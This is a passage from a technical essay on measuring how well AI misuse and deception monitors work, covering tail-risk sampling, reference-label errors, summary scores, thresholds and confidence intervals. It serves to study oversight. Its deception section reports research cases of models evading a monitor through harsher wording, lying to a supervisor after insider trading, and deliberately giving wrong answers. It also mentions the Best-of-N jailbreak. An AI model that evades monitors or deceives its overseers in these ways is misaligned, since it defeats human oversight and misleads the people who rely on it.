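Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do it in four steps:

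1. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely.
2. They sample replies from the unsafe version.
3. A judge, which is another language model, labels each reply harmful or harmless.
4. They weight each harmful reply by p / q, where p is its probability under the real model and q its probability under the unsafe one, and divide the sum by the number of samples.

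Suppose a particular harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000 under the real model and one in ten under the unsafe version. It will appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the unsafe version. Each occurrence counts as 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. As in a stratified sample, the weights correct for deliberate oversampling of the cases of interest.

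Angell and colleagues tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When they generated one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling produced similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the rarest replies. A reply with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from one of their main comparisons if the brute-force sample contained no harmful replies.

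Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model's weights to make the rare event more likely. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 128 samples per estimate, typically about 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of 16 of the true value.

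That is impressive for such rare events, but many of those events were simply the appearance of particular tokens (words or parts of words). An agent can misbehave in far more ways. If the altered model seldom produces some kinds of misbehavior, the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally, one of these rare kinds will appear with a very large weight and make the estimate far too high.

Other researchers extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour and converts it into a score, −log(−log p). At high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts exceeding a score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much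 larger set.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tested its forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 prompts were used to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts of the single riskiest prompt, across several sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than the probability of any useful instructions. On multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, the average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

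The extrapolation assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts. This assumption matters because small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the chance of a harmful reply at about one in a million. When they reworded the request without trying to bypass the model's safeguards, the chance rose to 19%.

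Even an accurate base rate, which measures how often misbehaviour occurs, doesn't by itself give a monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of that misbehaviour it flags. If the company knew that exactly 100 sessions a day were harmful, it could divide its 90 confirmed cases by 100 to get a sensitivity of 90%. But if the estimate of 100 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, there could be as many as 1,000 harmful sessions, and sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

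The judge also misses some cases. If it misses the same kinds of harm as the monitor, those cases will be absent from both the estimated total and the alerts, and the evaluation will overestimate the monitor's sensitivity.

These methods could contribute more directly by supplying test cases. An evaluator could run the monitor on the rare harmful outputs that importance sampling produces, then divide the total weight of the flagged outputs by the total weight of all the harmful outputs. This would estimate the monitor's sensitivity to harm the model can produce, with each output counted according to how likely the model is to produce it, but only for the prompts in the test and the kinds of harm that the judge recognises.

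## What happens when the reference labels are wrong?

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 10,000 items labelled benign, but 20 of them are in fact harmful. A perfect detector flags those 20 and nothing else, so its measured false-positive rate is 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%. The developer can't use the test to check a claim that the rate is 0.1%, because even a perfect detector would fail. A worse detector that flagged only 5 of the 20 harmful items and nothing else would pass, with a measured rate of 0.05%.

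Re-reading the alerts fixes most of this, because every false positive is among the flagged items. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 28 of the 10,000 items, and careful readers would find 18 of those 28 harmful. Errors that affect sensitivity take more work to find.

### How label errors distort each measure

Let v be the share of items labelled harmful that really are harmful, and w the share of items labelled harmless that are harmful. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's own errors, then:

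measured sensitivity = vS + (1 − v)F

measured false-positive rate = wS + (1 − w)F

*Diagnostic Accuracy of the Xpert MTB/RIF Assay for Lymph Node Tuberculosis* describes two ways an imperfect reference standard can make a test look less accurate than it is. Tuberculosis outside the lungs involves few bacteria, so a laboratory culture misses some cases. When Xpert detects one of these cases, the result is counted as a false positive. A composite standard, which combines several tests, may instead diagnose tuberculosis in people who don't have it, so Xpert's correct negative results are counted as missed cases. The review suggests comparing Xpert with both standards to get a more credible range for its accuracy.

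For the monitor in the running example, the damage depends on which sessions have the wrong label:

| Labelling error | Measured sensitivity | Measured false-positive rate | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.00% | 0.89% |
| Half the harmful sessions, chosen at random, labelled harmless | 90% | 1.00% | 0.45% |
| 100 random harmless sessions labelled harmful | 45.5% | 1.00% | 0.90% |
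| 100 of the monitor's false alerts labelled harmful | 95% | 0.99% | 1.88% |
| The monitor's ten misses labelled harmless | 100% | 1.00% | 0.89% |

If labellers wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless sessions as harmful, they would add 100 false cases to the 100 real ones and halve the measured sensitivity. But when the labels and the monitor make the same mistakes, the monitor looks better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* likewise notes that an imperfect reference can raise or lower measured sensitivity and specificity, depending on whether the reference and the test being evaluated err on the same patients.

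Shared errors can also make a comparison between detectors unfair. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests was badly biased only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's and the other's didn't. This could happen if a language model labelled the test sessions and one of the monitors ran on the same model.

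*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports that labellers also miss more positive cases when those cases are rare. In its field experiment, labellers missed fewer if they received feedback on a balanced mix of cases and gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Someone who labels well on a half-harmful test set may therefore do worse on real traffic, where harmful cases are rarer.

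### Test cases that are easier than real ones

Even when the labels are correct, test results are misleading if the test cases differ from those the detector will meet in use. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of blatant misuse and 60% of subtle misuse. On a test set where 90% of the harmful sessions are blatant, its sensitivity is 95%. If only 30% of the harmful sessions in real traffic are blatant, its sensitivity there is 72%.

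Harmless test sessions can also be too easy. A test set of recipes and homework questions, for example, would not reveal false alerts on security professionals, who legitimately do work that looks like hacking. If they accounted for 1% of harmless sessions in the running example, and a monitor flagged half of those sessions, they alone would cause about 5,000 false alerts a day.

Limiting a study to biopsied patients causes verification bias and can also cause spectrum bias. According to *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, this restriction leaves out lesions that looked benign on the scan. The remaining healthy patients are therefore probably harder to classify than usual. Breast-screening studies avoid this problem by using biopsies to confirm positive results and two years of follow-up to confirm negative ones.

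### Labels that depend on the detector

If the detector's output helps to decide the label, the detector is partly compared with itself. This is called incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* illustrates it with a study of whether hand X-rays predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the X-ray will seem to predict surgery well. In the three police studies the paper criticises, the field sobriety test was both the test under evaluation and part of the evidence that a person was impaired.

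An AI company risks the same bias if its reviewers see the monitor's score and explanation before they judge an alert. If the explanation led them to wrongly confirm 1% of the false alerts, measured precision would rise from 0.89% to 1.88%.

Developers who correct a benchmark after testing on it can introduce a milder form of this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that screens requests to AI systems. Its developers re-examined 1,420 of its apparent failures and concluded that 51.5% were benchmark mislabels, 45.6% were genuine errors and 2.9% were controversial. They blamed the labels for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms.

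They checked only the items where the classifier and the labels disagreed, so wrong labels that the classifier agreed with stayed in place. The bias can be small. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 items and 50 labels are wrong at random. It will disagree with the labels on about 140 items, and correcting only those gives a measured accuracy of 90.5%, when the true accuracy is 90%. The bias is larger if the classifier and the labels tend to be wrong on the same items, or if developers resolve doubtful cases in their own product's favor. A random sample of the agreements, judged by people who can't see the classifier's output, would test for both.

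*GLiGuard* (2026) inspected some of its classifier's errors, found debatable labels among the false positives, and inferred that the actual false-positive rate was lower than measured. That may be right, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Some of the apparent true negatives could also be harmful items with the wrong label, and correcting those labels would raise the rate.

### Categories on which experts disagree

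Some labels are disputed because the policy is unclear or two policies conflict. *CourtGuard* (2026) disputes some benchmark labels, including a "safe" label on an invented news story about a member of Congress taking bribes. It calls the story unsafe because one industry policy forbids false allegations about real people. A policy that allowed political fiction could support the original label.

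*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) counts policy disagreements separately from mislabels. Of 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of the classifier, 66.6% were genuine, 19.4% involved mislabels and 18.1% involved policy disagreements, with some errors in more than one group. The earlier study had no separate category for policy disagreements, so it may have counted some of them as mislabels.

Some cases remain undecided even when labellers follow the same policy. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 replies from AI models as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After settling their disagreements, they still considered 108 replies (45%) ambiguous. That share is not typical, because the sample deliberately included many replies that divided automatic judges. Labels also often differ on when the harm starts. In the Oxford misuse benchmark, two language models marked the same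 message as the start in only 67.5% of the traces checked.

Dropping ambiguous cases makes the test easier. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 clearly harmful sessions and 20 of 50 ambiguous ones, its sensitivity is 80% without the ambiguous sessions and 67% if they count as harmful. Reporting both figures lets readers see how much this choice changes the sensitivity.

### Why deception is hard to label

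A deception detector is meant to reveal when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test one. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling it requires judging what the system believes and wants, and a false statement alone isn't enough evidence for that.

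The behaviour may be only a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. It probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum plays dead without a theory about its predator. Another model was trained to summarise loan applications with a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It began to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but would want further experiments.

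In other tests the model may be acting. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president they were secure and described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but that label may be wrong, because an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They raise the same doubt about a popular test in which a model playing a trading bot trades on inside information and can then lie to its boss about it.

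A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found that Gemini was very hard to talk out of this. If Gemini believed the prompt, it was mistaken rather than lying. By contrast, after MASK prompts, Gemini nearly always identified itself correctly once told to stop role-playing.

Sometimes a model's own response suggests that the label is wrong. In an early version of another test, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help to build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, then often explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The test would count the wrong answer as deception, but a model trying to deceive the user would probably not reveal that the answer was deliberately wrong.

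Disagreement over what counts as deception can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test contains 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive", of which 60 are role-play and 40 are strategic deception. A detector that catches all 40 and ignores the role-play has a measured sensitivity of 40%, while one that flags all the role-play and nothing else scores 60%. If only strategic deception counts, their sensitivities are 100% and 0%.

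Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could label a transcript as deceptive when the model states an intention to deceive in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. These labels are usually clear, but researchers would be counting unstated deception as honesty, so a detector that only recognises talk of deceiving people could score perfectly. Researchers could instead try to detect any statement that the model believes to be false. Examples are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. Smith and colleagues think these methods are useful but insufficient, and also recommend varying the scenario to see whether the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the person it might be deceiving.

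### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If evaluators know how often a labelling method errs, they can correct an estimate of the base rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the standard formula. The share of items that a detector flags is pS + (1 − p)F, where p is the base rate. Solving for p gives:

p = (share flagged − F) / (S − F)

The monitor flags 10,089 of 1,000,000 sessions, or 1.0089%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 0.0089% / 0.89, or 0.01%, which is the true base rate.

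Now suppose the company has measured specificity as 98.99% when the true value is 99%, an error of 0.01 percentage points. The estimate becomes (1.0089% − 1.01%) / 0.8899, or about −0.001%, which would mean minus 12 harmful sessions a day. With an equal error in the other direction, the estimate is 212 sessions, more than twice the true number. To know the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3.8 million correctly labelled harmless sessions.

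Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. If the company did this, it would report no harmful sessions on a day that had 100. Reporting a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in S and F would be more honest, though *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that the interval Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly.

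The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of alarms from vibrating machinery, found that reviewers had a false-positive rate of 57.9% on a blind test of hard cases, but it put the rate at 5% to 10% for easier groups. It therefore corrected each group separately and used a range of error rates.

Correcting a detector's sensitivity and specificity for wrong labels is even harder. Sherwin's *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022) derives formulas for this from the reference standard's error rates. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* examines three similar methods, all requiring the test and the reference to err independently.

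### Language models as labellers

Language models now supply many reference labels because they are cheap to use. For two benchmarks in *PolyGuard* (2025), GPT-4o labeled the prompts as safe or unsafe twice, once under the policy of each of two safety classifiers, so each benchmark has two sets of reference labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to such labels. In its example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a model is right 20% of the time, this judge will score it at 42%. The judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that.

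People must label a sample to measure the judge's error rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels gave a 95% confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for estimating a model's accuracy, but ten points is 1,000 times the base rate in the running example.

When human labels are limited, it can be better to estimate the rate from them alone. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone. By their formula, even a judge that is right on 99% of positive items and 99% of negative items helps only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%.

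Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a correction can make a comparison worse. Two language models judged answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions with known answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with one figure for each judge:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw labels | −4.6, −3.8 | −12.7, −11.5 |
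| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9, −5.7 | −33.0, −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | −0.9, −0.8 | +14.9, +13.7 |

In biology, the judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so it was wrong to use the same error rates for both models. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate (S − F), which was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, and dividing by such small numbers magnified the error. PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the judge's labels less weight when they are uninformative. It put the correct model ahead but overstated the lead.

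Judges that work well on ordinary replies can fail on replies to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels on replies from models under attack and found accuracy close to chance. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had called harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals, so the judges would probably do better on a full set of replies. But attackers exploit false positives, sometimes unintentionally. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it has many chances to produce a harmless reply that a judge calls harmful. In one comparison, its reported success rate was the highest of any attack but became the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

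### What second opinions can repair

Double labelling is good at catching slips. If two people each wrongly mark one harmless session in 1,000 as harmful, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly mark only about one harmless session in a million. But requiring both to agree that a session is harmful would lose the harmful sessions that either of them missed, so a third person usually has to settle disagreements. Neither step helps when everyone misreads the policy in the same way or lacks the same information. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous on several kinds of request and still consistently disagreed with the human labels.

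Agreement statistics can hide errors that matter when harm is rare. In *SARSteer* (2025), a language model and people who couldn't see its labels agreed on 90.8% of 500 replies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81, usually considered very good. Yet the model called 43 of the 314 safe replies (13.7%) unsafe. If it had the same error rates in the running example, it would mark about 137,000 harmless sessions a day as harmful, and kappa would fall to about 0.001.

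Even a measured error rate may not be enough to correct a result. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models that label online conversations, found that their errors could depend on where a comment came in the conversation. Agreement with human labels didn't reveal the resulting bias, and correcting for average error rates didn't remove it. The paper recommends estimating the final result from human labels and using the model to choose which comments people read.

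*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest combines several of these checks when it estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Before using a language model for a new policy, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. It then has people review a random part of each daily sample, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the model's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. When the share jumps unexpectedly, experts re-read the positive items that affected the estimate most.

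At very low base rates, people could recheck every positive label. In the running example, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would mark about 200 sessions a day as harmful, which one person could check in less than two hours. But these checks wouldn't find the harmful sessions that the labeller missed.

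## Which summary score should be reported?

When the labels are correct, a test gives one sensitivity and one false-positive rate for each threshold. Developers often reduce these pairs to a single score, and the choice of score can change how good a monitor looks.

The table shows six common scores for the running example. The two middle columns are for the same monitor, first on a test set where half the sessions are harmful, then in deployment, where one in 10,000 is. The last column is for a better monitor with the same 90% sensitivity and a hundredth of the false alarms.

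| Score | Balanced test | Deployment | Deployment, better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.9998 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.995 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 70% | 70% | 97% |
| Sensitivity × specificity | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Net benefit, as a share of the maximum | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.88 |

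*The two areas and the sensitivity at 0.1% assume that the scores of harmful and harmless sessions follow bell curves of equal width. Net benefit assumes that one catch justifies 50 false alerts.*

### Areas under curves

The area under the ROC curve (ROC area), which the Oxford team reported as AUC, is the chance that a harmful session scores higher than a harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Even at 0.995, with 999,900 harmless sessions a day, a harmful session ranks below about 5,400 harmless ones on average. A few harmful sessions with very low scores account for most of that average. Half of the harmful sessions rank below at most 154 harmless ones. The ROC area therefore depends heavily on sessions that the monitor could catch only by raising thousands of false alerts.

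The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, so readers can't interpret the area without knowing the base rate of the test set. The base rate is 0.5 on the balanced test and 0.0001 in deployment, so an area of 0.38 in deployment is far better than chance.

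### Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate

Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate describes one threshold that the company might use, while both areas average over thresholds that it would never use. If the company can accept about 1,000 false alerts a day, it needs a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the monitor would then catch 70% of harmful sessions, compared with 46% at a rate of 0.01%.

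This score depends on the limit but not on the base rate. Readers can infer little about performance at 0.1% from a result at 10%, the limit in the Oxford misuse benchmark.

### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). On a balanced test of 2,000 sessions, the monitor scores 1,800 / 1,910, or 0.94. In deployment it scores 180 / 10,189, or 0.02. Pramod and colleagues avoided F1 because misuse is rare in real traffic but common in their benchmark.

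F1 can also rank monitors badly. A monitor that caught one harmful session a day and raised no false alerts would have an F1 of 0.020, slightly higher than the 0.018 of the monitor that catches 90.

*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (2025) reports a similar problem in a cancer-detection scenario, where a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The most sensitive test was the most useful, but F1 was highest for a more specific test. Evaluators can give sensitivity more weight through the parameter β. But the paper found no rational way to fix β in advance, because small changes in the base rate could make the rankings wrong again.

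### The product of sensitivity and specificity

A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero on the product of sensitivity and specificity. The product therefore avoids the main fault of accuracy, but when harm is rare, large changes in the number of false alarms barely affect it. Cutting false alarms from 9,999 a day to 100 raises the product only from 0.891 to 0.900, because specificity was already 99%. A monitor with 99% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate would also score 0.891, while raising about 100,000 false alarms a day.

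Guan and colleagues at OpenAI used this product in 2025 to measure monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) adopts the score and calls it g-mean². The score is reasonable for comparing models on constructed tests, where researchers set the base rate, but it would be a poor guide to a deployed monitor's alert burden.

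In some of these tests, nobody knows which individual answers are true cases. Researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint at one answer, and the monitor judges from the reasoning whether the cue influenced the model. If the model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the hint accounts for at least two-thirds of the hinted answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), following Guan and colleagues, divides the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags by this two-thirds. If the monitor flags half of them, its calculated sensitivity is 0.5 / 0.667, or 75%.

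*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that this figure is an upper limit, because the model might have given some of the flagged answers anyway. If the hint caused exactly two-thirds of the hinted answers, the true sensitivity could be as low as 25%. The two papers also calculate specificity differently. One combines results with and without the cue, and the other uses only results with it, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

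### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale by asking how many false alerts one catch is worth. If that number is K, then:

net benefit = TP − FP / K

Medical papers usually divide the result by the number of patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of surgery for ovarian tumours. A surgeon who performs the more extensive operation whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so K is 9. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to values of K from 19 down to 1.5.

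If one catch justifies 50 false alerts, the monitor's daily net benefit is 90 − 9,999 / 50, or about −110, and the company would be better off without it. The monitor is worth having only if a catch justifies more than 111 false alerts. If a catch justified more than about 99,000, having people read every session would be better than using the monitor.

A company may struggle to choose K, and K should differ between spam and help with a biological weapon. The company can instead calculate net benefit over a range of values of K. Medical researchers plot these results as a decision curve.

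### The dispute over imbalanced data

Many researchers believe that the ROC area is misleading when true cases are rare and that the precision-recall area is better. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) made an influential case for precision-recall plots. In one simulation, a classifier had 50% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 16%. About 75% of its alerts were correct with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, but only about 25% were correct when the number of negatives rose to 10,000. The ROC curve stayed the same, while the precision-recall curve fell.

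They also compared two simulated classifiers that both had a ROC area of 0.8. The precision-recall area was higher for the one that put many more true cases at the top of its ranking. On real data, they compared five tools in a search for 111 genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area (0.886) but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest precision-recall area (0.106) but a ROC area of 0.772.

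Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) repeated the simulations in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* and drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that the ROC curve stayed the same because the classifier did. Anyone who knows the base rate can use Bayes' rule to calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on both the classifier's quality and the base rate, and they found that subtracting or dividing by the base rate doesn't separate the two.

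Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial ROC area for users who care mainly about the top of the ranking. This measure covers only false-positive rates up to a limit such as 10%. It distinguished the two classifiers whose full ROC areas were equal.

Their experiments also show that the ROC area can mislead. Adding randomly chosen negatives to a test left the ROC area unchanged, but adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative pushed it towards 1 without changing the precision-recall area. Overly easy harmless sessions in a benchmark would inflate a monitor's ROC area in the same way.

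McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain how the two areas weight errors. Set the threshold at the score of each true case in turn, and average over those thresholds:

ROC area = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (F / share of all items flagged)

Here F is the false-positive rate and p is the base rate. Dividing by the share of items flagged gives extra weight to errors at high thresholds, where the detector flags few items. Suppose the monitor ranks a harmless session just above a harmful one, and the developer swaps them. The ROC area rises by about one hundred-millionth wherever the pair is in the ranking. The precision-recall area rises by 0.005 if the pair is ranked first and second, but the rise is more than 500,000 times smaller if the harmful session is the last of the day's 10,089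 alerts.

McDermott and colleagues therefore choose between the precision-recall area and the ROC area according to purpose, not how rare positives are. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are a serious problem and only the top candidates matter, as when chemists select a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend the ROC area when misses are a serious problem or when it is unknown how much harm each kind of error does.

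They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups with higher base rates. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this area mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed, with a mild effect where the groups' base rates differed most. Developers who select monitors by this area risk improving detection among users who often cause harm while neglecting it among users who rarely do.

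McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better than the ROC area for imbalanced data, and 167 of them gave no citation for the claim. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still says that the ROC area can be deceptive under severe imbalance and that the precision-recall curve is often more informative.

Van Calster and colleagues disagree, seeing "no grounds" for calling the ROC area misleading. They reject the precision-recall area because it ignores true negatives and has no clear interpretation, and partial areas because the lowest acceptable sensitivity or specificity depends on the base rate. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting the ROC area with net benefit, a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome,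 and a calibration plot, which compares those probabilities with how often the outcome occurs. Neither the ROC area nor the precision-recall area measures calibration, because both depend only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold for surgery.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas as summary scores when users need to limit the share of alerts that are false. The precision-recall area uses the best precision at each level of sensitivity, whereas the paper finds the best sensitivity within a limit on the share of false alerts. If the company in the running example required half of all alerts to be true, the monitor would catch only about 36% of harmful sessions.

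All sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether a summary score should describe a detector at one base rate or independently of the base rate, and about how much errors at the top of the ranking should count. They are also partly addressing different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly defended the precision-recall plot as a way of seeing how a classifier would perform in use, while McDermott and colleagues criticised the area under the precision-recall curve as a general way of choosing between models. A company that knows roughly how many alerts it can review can choose a monitor by comparing sensitivity at that number of alerts, so it doesn't need the area under either the ROC or the precision-recall curve.

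### Choosing the threshold

Choosing a threshold on the test data, as in the Oxford benchmark, gives optimistic results. A developer can avoid this by splitting the labelled sessions into two parts, choosing the threshold on one, and measuring performance on the other. Sessions generated from the same script belong in the same part, or the test data will be too similar to the data used to choose the threshold.

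Some developers choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, whatever the consequences of each kind of error. In the running example, the best threshold by this index has a sensitivity of 96.4% and a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Each day, the company would catch about six more harmful sessions than at the original threshold and raise about 25,600 more false alerts. A threshold based on the consequences of errors or on the review budget makes more sense.

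Even a threshold chosen on held-out data may miss its target false-positive rate. Suppose the developer wants a rate of 0.1% and has 10,000 harmless sessions. The developer sets the threshold as low as possible without producing more than ten false alerts on those sessions. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, or roughly 500 to 1,800 false alerts a day in deployment.

Tied scores can make the target false-positive rate unreachable. Many language-model monitors score suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10. If 0.5% of harmless sessions score 10 and another 1.5% score 9, the available false-positive rates are 0.5%, 2% and higher. The monitor can meet a 0.1% target only by flagging nothing. When a monitor in the Oxford benchmark had this problem, Pramod and colleagues reported the lowest false-positive rate it could reach (86% in one case), which is more informative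 than leaving the result blank.

Averaging several scores for each session can break some ties. The Oxford team averaged five scores for most of its models, which allows 46 possible values instead of ten. Averaging doesn't help with harmless sessions that score 10 every time. The company could review a random fifth of the tied sessions to get from 0.5% to 0.1%, but it would also miss four-fifths of the harmful sessions among them.

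Tied scores also affect the areas under the curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that software can draw the ROC curve through tied items as if the positives came first, as if the negatives came first, or halfway between the two. Putting the positives first inflates the area, because the monitor didn't rank them above the tied negatives.

### Attaching confidence intervals

Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for almost any of these scores. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After perhaps 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Van Calster and colleagues did this for a model that predicts ovarian cancer. The ROC area was 0.91 (interval 0.89 to 0.93) on 894 patients, 434 of whom had cancer.

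The draws should follow the structure of the data. If a test contains many sessions from each script, the evaluator should draw whole scripts rather than individual sessions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* similarly resamples questions as well as answers. To include uncertainty about the threshold, the evaluator should also resample the data used to choose it and choose it again in every draw. To compare two monitors tested on the same sessions, the evaluator should use the same draws for both and report an interval for the difference.

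Bootstrapping fails when the test has no false alarms, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. The rule of three gives a usable upper limit instead.

### Recalculating at several base rates

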